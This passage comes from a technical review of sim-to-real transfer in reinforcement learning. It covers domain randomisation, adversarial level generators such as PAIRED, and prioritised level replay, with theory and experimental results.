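The effect of randomisation is clearer in the vision system, a separate network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. Without randomisation, its average orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. Randomisation also reduced the position error on real images from 69 mm to 6.5 mm.

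For the full cube, a conventional solver chose the moves and the hand carried them out. OpenAI reported success in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20% for the hardest scrambles, which took 26. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

### Other ways to choose the distribution

*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) distinguishes static randomisation, which samples from a fixed distribution, from adaptive methods that change the distribution during training. OpenAI's rule is adaptive but uses only the student's scores in simulation.

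Active domain randomisation, which Bhairav Mehta and colleagues introduced in 2020, also needs no data from the real robot. It runs the student in a reference simulator and in randomised ones, and trains a second network to identify the type of simulator from the student's behaviour. The generator earns more reward for settings that make the two types easier to distinguish. Training therefore concentrates on conditions that change what the student does. But a setting can change the student's behaviour without making it fail, so this reward doesn't directly measure weakness.

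Other methods compare the simulator with the real machine. SimOpt, for example, runs the current policy on the robot and shifts the distribution of simulator settings towards those that reproduce the robot's behaviour. This can correct a poor initial guess, but it requires repeated and possibly unsafe runs with an unfinished policy.

Offline domain randomisation avoids those runs by using data recorded before training. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe several versions:

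- DROID adjusts the simulator until it closely reproduces a single human demonstration.
- BayesSim trains a network to predict which parameter values are plausible, given the recorded behaviour.
- DROPO fits both the centre and the spread of a normal distribution over the parameters, so it also estimates how uncertain they are.

Each record in DROPO's data consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. If P(s′ | s, a, θ) is the probability of that next state in a simulator with settings θ, the method chooses the distribution p that maximises

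Σ log E[P(s′ | s, a, θ)], with θ drawn from p.

DROPO fits a distribution over simulator settings, giving more weight to those that make the recorded movements likely across all the records. Training then samples settings from this distribution. In simulated benchmarks, DROPO transferred better than DROID, BayesSim and uniform randomisation.

### Recent tests on hardware

The choice of ranges decided the outcome in a small experiment by Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*. Their machine was a cart with a hanging pendulum, and the task was to swing the pendulum upright by moving the cart. A first controller, trained without randomisation, reversed the motor so violently that a plastic wheel broke in under two seconds. The researchers then added a filter to smooth the motor commands and tried several training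 schemes:

| Randomised parameters | Size of variation | Episodes over which the range widened | Worked on the real cart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | No |
| Three motor parameters | ±5% | 100 | Yes |
| The same three and hinge friction | ±10% | 500 | No |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 100 | No |

Xu and Tran also trained versions of the last two schemes with full-width ranges from the start, and those failed too. The successful controller typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pendulum upright. It had also done best in simulation, righting the pendulum in all 100 tests under severe disturbance, compared with 82 or 83 for controllers trained without randomisation.

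The experiment shows that more randomisation can be worse, but not that adding hinge friction caused the failure, because the range and the length of the widening schedule changed at the same time. A separate controller, which only had to keep an upright pendulum balanced, transferred without any randomisation, so an accurate simulator can be enough for an easier task.

Broad variation worked better for robots that rely on cameras. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It randomised the background, lighting, distracting objects on the table, table height and camera position. Models trained without variation had low success rates on the real robot, and models trained with all five varied had the highest. Changing the background or camera position in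 every frame, rather than once per episode, improved real-world success by a further 3% to 8%, approximately.

The difference from the cart makes sense because the colour of a wall does not affect the right way to pick up a cup, so a model can learn to ignore it. A change in motor strength often changes the right action, and a policy that has to work for every strength may perform poorly at the actual strength.

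Neither study tests ranges that react to the student. Xu and Tran widened their ranges on a fixed schedule, so OpenAI's block experiment remains more direct evidence on that question.

### What the theory shows

The main theoretical result concerns how much regret a policy trained on randomised simulators can have on the real machine. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) assume a finite set of M candidate simulators, one of which matches reality, but the developer doesn't know which. Training samples all M equally often and finds the policy with the highest average return.

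For the first part of the proof, suppose that some policy has a regret of at most C on every candidate, so its average regret is also at most C. The randomised policy has the highest average return and therefore the lowest average regret, so its average regret is at most C too. Its regrets on the M candidates then add up to at most MC. Since no regret is negative, none of them, including its regret on the real machine, can exceed MC.

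Chen and colleagues then construct a policy with a small C. It explores to learn how the machine behaves and uses what it learns to act well. For an episode of H steps, with a reward of at most 1 per step, this gives a bound on the regret of order

D √(M³ H log(MH)).

The bound assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, where D is called the diameter. It grows more slowly than H, so the regret per step shrinks as episodes get longer. If every pair of candidates also differs clearly in at least one situation, the agent can identify the real machine, and the regret grows only with a power of log H.

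The result has demanding conditions:

- The real machine must be one of the candidates.
- Training must find the policy with the best average return.
- The policy must remember what has happened in the episode.
- The agent must be able to recover from every state. A robot that can break, or fall and never get up, violates this condition, and the regret can then grow in proportion to H.

The bound is also too loose to predict regret in practice. With 100 candidates, a diameter of 10 and an assumed constant of 1, it falls below the worst possible regret only for episodes longer than about 2.6 billion steps. Chen and colleagues also show that every policy has regret of at least order √(DMH) on some set of candidates.

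Continuous ranges contain infinitely many simulators, so the theorem for this case replaces M, the number of simulators, with 1/ν, where ν is the probability that a randomly drawn simulator is close to the real machine. It also requires the policy's return to change smoothly near the real machine's settings. Widening a range can bring the real machine inside it, but widening it further lowers ν and weakens the guarantee.

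Sharper results exist for linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus noise. In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate the unknown weights from N experiments and compare three ways to design a controller. Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact. Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a region around the estimate. Their version of robust control minimises the largest regret over the same region, an instance of the minimax-regret rule.

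For certainty equivalence and domain randomisation, the excess cost over the best controller is bounded by a constant times

tr(HF⁻¹)/N.

In this formula, H measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in the estimate, F measures how much information the experiments provide, and tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. As N grows, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The corresponding bound for robust control can be larger, by a factor of at most the number of unknown weights. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this gap is real but have not proved it.

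For randomisation to achieve this rate, the region it samples from has to shrink as data accumulate. The bound has a term proportional to the variance of the sampled weights, so a region of fixed width would leave an error term that more experiments could not remove. The method therefore samples uniformly from a confidence region whose width falls roughly as 1/√N.

A one-dimensional example shows why a developer might still want some spread. Suppose the state grows by a factor of 1.05 per step without control, but the estimated factor is 1.01. If control inputs are heavily penalised, certainty equivalence reduces the true factor by only 0.0424, to 1.0076, so the state keeps growing. A robust controller designed for a region that includes the true value keeps the system stable.

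In simulations with 500 random seeds, both randomisation and robust control needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise a small linear system. With more data, randomisation improved faster than robust control. No one has yet proved that randomisation has an advantage when data is scarce. The analysis also assumes that the controller observes the whole state and that the real system has the same linear form as the model.

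For the offline method, Fickinger and colleagues prove consistency: with enough recorded data, the fitted distribution converges to the true settings, and its spread shrinks to zero. The theorem assumes that:

- the real machine belongs to the simulator's family, and the records are independent samples of its behaviour;
- the simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with its parameters, which lie within known limits;
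- every recorded movement has a probability above some fixed minimum under every distribution the method considers;
- no other distribution over the parameters would predict the same behaviour.

Convergence holds with probability 1 under one more condition, which limits how fast the log-likelihood can change with the fitted distribution. The fourth assumption fails if, for example, the recordings determine only the ratio of motor strength to mass. The first fails whenever the simulator omits a real effect. Since the fitted spread disappears in the limit, the method ends up measuring the parameters precisely and no longer randomises them. That is ideal if the simulator's equations are right, but it leaves no allowance for effects they omit.

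### A safety limit that randomisation misses

Simulators can be varied and close to reality yet still share the same error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can lead an agent to exceed a safety limit. The agent receives rewards for doing its task and separate costs for unsafe behaviour, and its expected total cost must stay below the limit.

The agent makes one choice between two actions. Either may lead to a risky state, which brings both a reward and a cost at every later step, or to a safe state with neither. Suppose the limit allows a 55% chance of entering the risky state, and the chances are as follows:

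| Action | Chance in every simulator | Chance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 55% | 60% |
| Careful | 50% | 55% |

The randomised policy chooses the bold action, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation but breaks it in reality. Each simulator is wrong by only five percentage points, and the same example can be built with any smaller error. Averaging can't help because all the simulators err in the same direction.

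SPiDR fixes this by adding a penalty to the simulated cost. It proves that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that depends on how far the simulators are from reality, so a penalty at least as large as that term guarantees safety. In the example, the ideal penalty would raise both chances by five points, which rules out the bold action and leaves the careful one exactly at the limit.

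The true error is unknown, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At each step it gives the same state and action to several randomly drawn simulators and adds up the variances of the next states they predict. It then multiplies this sum by a chosen constant and adds the result to the cost. Training can use any standard algorithm that handles a cost limit. In simulated tests, eight simulators per step were enough to stay within the limits, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

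In tests on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot (ten per policy), policies trained with ordinary randomisation clearly broke the cost limits they had met in simulation, while SPiDR's policies met the limits on both machines. The car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the policy from ordinary randomisation drove too fast and often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods earned similar rewards. SPiDR's policies completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, an earlier method for safe training under uncertainty, succeeded in about 12%.

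The guarantee for the practical version depends on the penalty being large enough. As and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty exists if reality is close to the average simulator, the states are bounded and the predictions always have some spread. An error shared by all the simulators is still hard to detect. In the two-action example the simulators are identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal that they are all wrong by five points.

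### Failures that need several rare values

Random sampling also rarely produces failures that require several things to go wrong together, even when the simulator includes the real machine and models it perfectly. Suppose a robot falls only if friction, battery voltage, payload, sensor delay and floor slope are each in the worst tenth of their ranges. With independent draws, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so a million training episodes would include about ten such cases.

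Ten examples may be too few to learn from, and failing all ten lowers the student's average success rate by only 0.001 percentage points. If the real machine lies in this corner of the level space, Chen and colleagues' bound for continuous ranges is weak, because 1/ν is at least about 100,000 when only draws from that corner count as close to the real machine.

Automatic domain randomisation does not solve the problem, because each of its tests sets one parameter to the edge of its range and draws the rest at random. Even when that parameter is one of the five and is set to its bad end, the other four are all in their worst tenth in only 1 in 10,000 tests. The average score at that edge can therefore stay high, and the ranges keep widening, even if the student always fails when all five are near their bad ends.

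The real frequency may be much higher than 1 in 100,000, because real conditions are often correlated. A cold, wet day can both make the floor slippery and weaken the battery. A developer who knows about such links can sample the linked values jointly. Without that knowledge, the developer needs a generator that uses the student's failures to choose all five values at once in order to find the combination efficiently.

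## Training an adversary to build levels

A generator can find damaging combinations of settings by learning from the student's failures. The generator is usually a second reinforcement-learning agent, often called an adversary, that earns reward when the student does badly. Early adversaries disturbed a robot while it moved. Later ones build a complete level before the student starts, which is much harder to learn.

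### Adversaries that push the robot

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained adversaries to push simulated robots off balance. They reasoned that an error in a simulator acts on a robot much like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect resembles a force at the feet that opposes the motion. A student that withstands well-aimed pushes should therefore also cope with errors in the simulated masses and friction, and the developer does not have to list every parameter that might be wrong.

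At each time step, both agents observe the state of the robot. The student moves the joints, and the adversary applies forces at points that the researchers picked in advance: the foot of the one-legged hopper, both feet of the walker, the middle of a pole balanced on a cart. If the student's reward is r, the adversary's is −r. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Update the student several times while the adversary's policy stays fixed.
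2. Update the adversary several times while the student's policy stays fixed.

The adversary has to keep learning because a student that faces a fixed adversary may learn to resist only that adversary's pushes.

Some of the learned tactics were easy to interpret. When the cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up more and risked running off its track. A push the other way would have done less harm, since the student could have recovered by slowing the cart.

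The researchers trained 50 students per task with an adversary and 50 without. The best student of each kind, tested without any disturbance, earned these rewards:

| Task | Without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |

With an adversary, the best students did better on two tasks and slightly worse on two others. The average over all 50 students was higher on every task except the pendulum, where it was about the same, so the main benefit may have been fewer failed training runs. Students trained with an adversary also generally kept more of their reward when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction, although the adversary had never altered either.

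The developer has to limit the adversary's force. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and raising the limit concentrates training on worse outcomes. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always stop the student from doing its task. They give no rule for choosing the limit, so the developer must find it by trial and error.

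Later methods adjust the adversary's strength automatically. *LiRA* (2024) did this with a real walking robot that learned for 160 episodes, or about 80 minutes. It kept the disturbance at the level of ordinary noise for the first half of training and strengthened it later. Under large disturbances, the robot learned to reduce its stiffness and walk in the direction of the push.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, change what the adversary maximises. If cₜ is the student's cost at step t and wₜ is the adversary's force, the adversary maximises the ratio

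E[Σ γᵗcₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ‖wₜ‖²].

If the adversary doubles every push, the denominator quadruples, so the adversary gains only if the student's cost more than quadruples. The student still minimises its own cost. Lee and Lee tested the method on a cart that balances two linked rods, replacing the adversary with a constant sideways force. At a force of 4, their students fell in 8% of episodes, while students from five other methods, including plain adversarial training and domain randomisation, fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's limit of 5 in training, their students fell in 78% of episodes and the others in 87% to 100%.

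The ratio did not help on the easier task of balancing a single rod. Plain adversarial training performed better under the strongest force, and domain randomisation performed better with the worst combination of masses, but both differences could be due to chance. A gentler adversary seems to help most when a strong one can cause a fall that ends the episode.

A student can also become too specialised against the one adversary it trains with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) tested this by training a new adversary against each finished student. Students trained against a single adversary coped fairly well with random noise in their actions, but they did worse against the new adversary than students trained against a group. The method updates only the few adversaries in the group that currently do the most damage. When the researchers updated all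 of them, the students did poorly against the most damaging adversary in the group they had trained with.

### PAIRED step by step

Limiting the adversary's strength works for forces because a weak push does little harm. Mazes have no comparable setting, since a single block in a corridor can cut off the goal. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, instead uses a second agent to check whether a level can be solved. Dennis and colleagues call the student the protagonist and the second agent the antagonist. Both are neural networks of the same design, and each round of training has four steps:

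1. The generator builds a maze. It sees the unfinished grid, the number of steps taken so far and a list of 50 random numbers, which allows it to build a different maze each time. It places the starting position, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, and chooses among 169 cells each time. If it picks an occupied cell for a block, nothing happens, so a maze can have fewer than 50 blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the maze.
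3. The algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. PPO updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase the estimated regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Three mazes show what the estimate captures:

| Maze | Best achievable return | Antagonist's best run | Protagonist's mean | Estimated regret | True regret |
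|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the antagonist does well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but neither agent solves it | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The estimate is correct for the first two mazes. The generator receives no reward for the third, although the protagonist has the most to learn there. PAIRED can detect a weakness only if the antagonist does not share it.

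Using the antagonist's best run makes the estimate less dependent on bad luck. If both agents reach the goal in half their attempts and earn 0.9 when they do, their mean returns are both 0.45 and the difference is zero. The antagonist's best run shows that 0.9 was possible, and subtracting the protagonist's mean from it gives an estimate of 0.45. But a lucky run also counts as evidence of what was possible, even if no policy could achieve it reliably.

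Among mazes that the protagonist fails, the estimate is also higher for easier ones. In these experiments, an agent that reached the goal in M of the 250 permitted steps earned a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/250. If the protagonist fails completely, the generator earns 0.91 for a maze that the antagonist solves in 25 steps, but 0.46 for one that takes 150 steps. The generator should therefore start with short routes and move to longer ones as the protagonist improves.

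The two maze-running agents can train on either the estimated regret or the ordinary maze reward, in which case only the generator uses the regret. Students trained on the maze reward learned to solve longer mazes. Dennis and colleagues suspect this is because the regret signal is noisy, since it depends on how well the other agent happened to do. They still used regret to train the agents in their main transfer tests.

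### What the equilibrium theorem requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy satisfies minimax regret if two conditions hold:

- The three agents are in a Nash equilibrium.
- The antagonist and the generator cannot gain even by changing their policies together.

The proof treats the antagonist and the generator as one player, who picks a level and a policy for it. The game then has two players and is zero-sum, so the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimises its largest possible loss. This loss is the protagonist's largest true regret, because the combined player can pair any level with the best policy for that level.

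A Nash equilibrium does not imply the second condition. Suppose that some mazes have a locked door and a key, and that neither agent has learned to use keys. If only the generator changes and starts building mazes that require the key, both agents fail and the estimated regret is zero. If only the antagonist changes and learns to use keys, it gains nothing because no maze requires one. Neither gains unless both change, so training can settle in a state where neither agent ever learns to open a locked door.

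This appears to happen in practice. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tested PAIRED on mazes with keys and doors in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. PAIRED's students did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. Mead and colleagues point out that the antagonist has trained on the same levels as the protagonist, so an obstacle new to one is usually new to the other.

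Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can still prove that, at equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The protagonist could always match the antagonist's score by copying its policy, so the antagonist cannot score higher on the levels the generator chooses. It cannot score higher on any other level either, because the generator would switch to that level. The result means little if the antagonist is weak, because two agents that both fail at every locked door satisfy it.

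That suggests using a stronger antagonist, and the researchers tried two ways to get one. The first compared the best agent in a population with the population's average. The second used two agents and treated whichever did better on a level as the antagonist. The students trained with these versions transferred worse than the original method's student, though they could still solve some of the hard mazes. Neither version has a fixed antagonist for the generator to cooperate with, which may explain the worse transfer.

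Training may never reach the equilibrium that both theorems assume, and some later methods for choosing levels come with convergence guarantees for that reason.

### Results in mazes and on the hopper

The maze experiments compared PAIRED with random mazes, a worst-case adversary and a population of worst-case adversaries. PAIRED's mazes began with short routes and few blocks and gradually became harder, as expected from the adversary's incentive. Its students learned to solve mazes with longer routes than the other students did. Students trained with either kind of worst-case adversary could solve mazes with routes about as long as those solved by students trained on random mazes.

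Each method had five training runs, and each trained student attempted every test maze ten times. PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% of attempts on the hand-designed map Labyrinth and 18% on another, Maze. Students trained on random mazes never reached the goal on either map, and the worst-case adversary's students rarely did. All the methods did well on simple test mazes, except that the worst-case adversary's students did significantly worse on random mazes with 50 blocks.

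These results favour PAIRED, but the 18% success rate is based on nine successes in 50 attempts by five trained students. The researchers also chose the training settings using validation mazes that included another labyrinth and another maze. They tuned the worst-case adversary in the same way, so the comparison is fair. However, absolute success rates might be lower on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

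The way the generator built mazes strongly affected what students learned to solve. An alternative version went through all 169 cells in order, placing the start, the goal, a block or nothing in each. Students trained with that version solved mazes with routes of only about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the standard version. The researchers suggest that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so both agents fail on almost everything and the generator gets no signal from which to improve.

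In the hopper test, the worst-case adversary that drove the student's reward to zero was simpler than the one used by Pinto and colleagues, because its torques depended only on the time step and not on what the robot was doing. In the PAIRED version, the protagonist and the antagonist received the same torques, so any difference in return came from how they responded. Since the worst-case adversary ended up with the robot's full strength, the experiment shows that PAIRED needs less tuning of the force limit, but not that it beats a worst-case adversary whose limit is well chosen.

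### Why PAIRED often fails to train

Later tests were less favourable. Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED's students did about as well on ordinary test mazes as students trained on random mazes. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) traced much of the problem to the generator's task.

The generator receives one reward per level, after both agents have played it. A maze has more than 169 parameters, and building one takes 52 steps in the original version. If the maze earns 0.5, the generator has to learn from that one number which of its placements mattered. The same maze may also earn a different reward later, because both agents keep changing.

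Under these conditions, the generator's choices often become nearly deterministic too early in training, so it produces a narrow range of levels. This problem is called entropy collapse, because entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is and falls to zero when the generator always picks the same cell. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, PAIRED's generator used fewer and fewer blocks as training went on, so its students rarely practised in corridors.

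Training failed differently in CarRacing. Early on, the generator found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. Because the protagonist never caught up, the generator could earn a high reward from very simple tracks, and after about 2 million steps its tracks became much simpler. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had used the same learning algorithm on the same tracks. The generator sets only 12 control points per track, so training can fail even when the building process is short.

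Mediratta and colleagues tried two main repairs. An entropy bonus rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Imitation makes the protagonist copy the antagonist, on the grounds that an antagonist that can already drive the track is a ready-made teacher. It adds a penalty to the protagonist's training loss:

loss = PPO loss + E[D(π′ ‖ π)].

Here π is the protagonist's policy, π′ is the antagonist's, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. In two-way imitation, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

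The table shows the average return on the 20 Formula One circuits and the average success rate on 12 test mazes. The last row gives results for existing methods that store and reuse levels. The first two columns of that row are for Robust PLR, which replays random levels with high scores, and the third is for ACCEL, which also edits them.

| Method | CarRacing | Mazes, trained with 25 blocks | Mazes, trained with up to 60 blocks |
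|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way imitation | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way imitation | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With entropy bonus and two-way imitation | **641** | 39% | 45% |
| Robust PLR or ACCEL | 531 | **64%** | **61%** |

Most of the improvement comes from the entropy bonus, which partly restores the original method. Dennis and colleagues used an entropy bonus for the generator in their maze transfer tests, but the PAIRED baseline here had none. Imitation is less dependable. With the bonus, two-way imitation gave the best CarRacing result, but both kinds of imitation did slightly worse than the bonus alone on mazes with up to 60 blocks. Imitation also makes the two agents more alike, which could weaken the signal the generator learns from.

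With the right combination, PAIRED clearly beat Robust PLR in CarRacing and came close to the replay methods in the mazes. But the right combination differed in each of the three cases, and the researchers had to search for it. They chose their settings using three circuits and three mazes that also appear in the final tests, which may make the repaired versions look slightly better than they are. The comparison with ACCEL in the mazes with up to 60 blocks is also inexact, because PAIRED trained for 250 million steps and ACCEL for 400 million.

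The regret estimate may be a separate weakness. Mediratta and colleagues replaced the trained generator with random edits to stored levels, but still scored each level by the difference between the two agents' performance. In the mazes and BipedalWalker, this method did worse than ACCEL, which edits levels in the same way but scores them using only one student.

### Making the generator's task easier

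Another approach is to give the generator fewer decisions to make. CLUTR, which Abdus Salam Azad and colleagues introduced in 2023, first learns a compressed representation of levels, in which a short list of numbers describes a complete maze. The generator then chooses those numbers instead of placing objects one by one. CLUTR still uses an antagonist to estimate regret, so it cannot detect weaknesses that both agents share.

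ADD, introduced by Hojun Chung and colleagues in 2024, replaces the object-placing agent with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic levels by removing a little of the noise at a time. ADD uses an estimate of the student's regret to steer this process towards levels that the student finds difficult. Because the model has already learned what levels normally look like, ADD does not have to start from nothing, as PAIRED's generator does.

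Learned generators also need a great deal of experience, which takes a lot of computation to collect because the student has to play each level, and perhaps train on it, to show whether it was useful. Dexun Li and colleagues proposed a teacher for cases where the number of training levels is limited. It receives a summary of what the student can currently do and uses it to choose the next levels. A generative model supplies artificial examples of how students respond to levels, so the teacher can learn from fewer real interactions.

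### Building the level while the student explores

DEGen, short for Dynamic Environment Generation, gives the generator feedback during an episode instead of only at the end. Mead and colleagues use the fact that the student sees only 5 × 5 cells at a time, so the rest of the maze does not have to exist yet. An episode runs as follows:

1. The student starts at a random position in an empty, undecided grid.
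2. The generator fills every undecided cell in the student's view. For each one, it decides whether the cell is empty or holds a wall, the goal, a key or a door, with at most one goal, one key and one door per maze.
3. The student takes one action.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the episode ends. Cells that have been filled stay as they are.

The reward can be split up because common regret scores are averages over the student's time steps. If Gₜ is the estimate at step t and the episode lasts T steps, the level's score is (1/T) Σ Gₜ. Suppose the student sees new cells at step 10 and next sees new ones at step 13. The last cell that the generator fills at step 10 then earns (G₁₀ + G₁₁ + G₁₂)/T. The parts of the reward add up to the full score, but each arrives soon after the decisions that affected it. The generator also makes no decisions about cells that the student never sees, since those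 decisions would only add noise.

DEGen needs no antagonist, because its score, MNA, estimates regret from one student's returns and value function. To keep the levels varied, the generator gets an entropy bonus for its choice of cell and a penalty when its choice of contents strays from fixed probabilities: 48.5% each for a wall and an empty cell, and 1% each for the goal, the key and the door. The student's random choices also add variety, because a different path leads to a different maze.

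The researchers compared DEGen with an ordinary generator that also used MNA but built the complete maze in advance. On standard test mazes, DEGen's students succeeded in 96% of attempts, students trained on random mazes in 76%, and the ordinary generator's students in 34%. The replay methods PLR and ACCEL came close to DEGen, with 92% and 91%, when they also used MNA as their score.

The advantage over replay was larger in mazes where the student had to fetch a key and unlock a door. Random mazes rarely require the key, and they do so less often as the grid grows. The researchers trained students on grids of three sizes and then measured their success on the same set of test mazes:

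| Size of the training mazes | DEGen | PLR with MNA | ACCEL with MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 93% | 84% | 90% |
| 17 × 17 | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| 21 × 21 | 80% | 43% | 31% |

Each figure is an average over eight training runs. DEGen and PLR were level at the middle size, but at the largest size DEGen's success rate was almost twice PLR's. The result at the largest size fits the explanation that replay depends on random sampling to find useful mazes, while a trained generator can learn to build them.

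One DEGen training run took about 26 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 7 hours for PLR and 6 for ACCEL. The researchers compared the methods after equal numbers of student updates rather than equal computing time, and they accept that replay may be the better choice for small mazes. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to their storage places, students trained with DEGen solved 49% of the test puzzles, those trained with ACCEL and a different regret score solved 51%, and those trained on random puzzles solved none.

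Building a level during play also changes the game, because the generator can react to the student's choices. DEGen's generator can, for example, make the left-hand corridor a dead end after the student has turned left. The student may therefore face harder situations than any fixed distribution of mazes would produce, and the equilibrium theorem for PAIRED does not cover this case.

The method also requires the program to identify which parameters affect what the student is about to see. This is simple in a grid, where each parameter describes one cell. Mead and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder in three-dimensional games and robotics. The generator has to choose some parameters before the episode begins, such as a robot's mass, which affects its first step.

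## Replaying and editing hard levels

Replay methods sample levels at random, keep the most useful ones, and train the student on them repeatedly, so they do not need a trained generator.

### Prioritised level replay

Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced prioritised level replay (PLR) in 2021. It keeps a buffer of stored levels, up to 4,000 in the later maze experiments. For each level it records a score and the time of the student's last visit. The score estimates how much the student could still learn there, usually from the errors of its value function. Training repeats four steps:

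1. With a fixed probability, the replay rate, pick a level from the buffer. Otherwise generate a new random level.
2. Let the student play the level and train on the result.
3. Score the level from that episode and record the time.
4. If the level is new and the buffer is full, find the stored level with the lowest replay probability. Replace it if the new level's score is higher.

The probability of replaying stored level i depends on its score and on the age of that score:

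P(i) = (1 − ρ) · h(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / Σ h(Sⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σ (c − Cⱼ)

Here Sᵢ is the level's score, Cᵢ is the episode in which the student last played the level, and c is the current episode. A common choice for h is 1 divided by the level's rank, which gives 1 for the highest score, 1/2 for the next and so on. A smaller β favours the top ranks more strongly, and ρ sets the weight given to the time since the level was last played.

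Age matters because a score describes the student as it was on its last visit. The effect is visible in a buffer of three levels with the settings from the maze experiments, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3:

| Rank by score | Episodes since last visit | Probability from score alone | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 2 | 30 | 9% | 15% |
| 3 | 60 | 2% | 20% |

The third level overtakes the second because its score is twice as old.

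The first tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. They measured the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's return on its training levels and on new ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that PLR significantly narrowed this gap in 7 of the 16 games, compared with uniform sampling. When combined with a method that randomly alters the images the agent sees, PLR did so in 10. An older curriculum, which chose levels by the agent's returns, narrowed the gap in only two games and widened it in some others.

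### Training only on replayed levels

Ordinary PLR trains the student on both new random levels and replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues analysed this as a game with two teachers, one that picks the levels with the highest regret and one that picks levels at random. The student maximises its average return over the mixture of their levels. If all returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share p of training uses the regret-maximising teacher's levels, then at a Nash equilibrium the student's worst-case regret is at most 2(1 − p) above the smallest possible.

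The proof starts from the fact that leaving out the random levels changes any policy's average return by at most 1 − p. The student has the best average with those levels included, so without them another policy can beat its average by at most 2(1 − p). The remaining levels are the ones on which the student's regret is largest, so its worst-case regret exceeds the minimum by at most 2(1 − p).

For p = 0.9, the bound is 0.2. For p = 0.5, it is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. Random levels can also increase the student's regret. Jiang and colleagues constructed a game in which the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.5, but a student at equilibrium with p = 0.5 can have a regret of almost 0.75.

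The bound falls to zero when p = 1. The researchers therefore proposed robust PLR, in which the student trains only on levels from the buffer and plays new random levels only to score them. With a replay rate of 0.5, this discards half the training data.

The theorem assumes that the buffer maximises regret perfectly. A real buffer contains only levels that random sampling has already found, and it ranks them by an estimate of regret. That may be why practice does not always match the theory. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) observe that replay methods tend to work best when the student also trains on some unfiltered random levels.

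### Results in mazes and on Formula 1 circuits

Jiang and colleagues trained students on mazes with up to 25 blocks and on random CarRacing tracks, with ten runs per method. The table shows average returns on eight kinds of test maze and on the 20 Formula 1 circuits:

| Method | Test mazes | Formula 1 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
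| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

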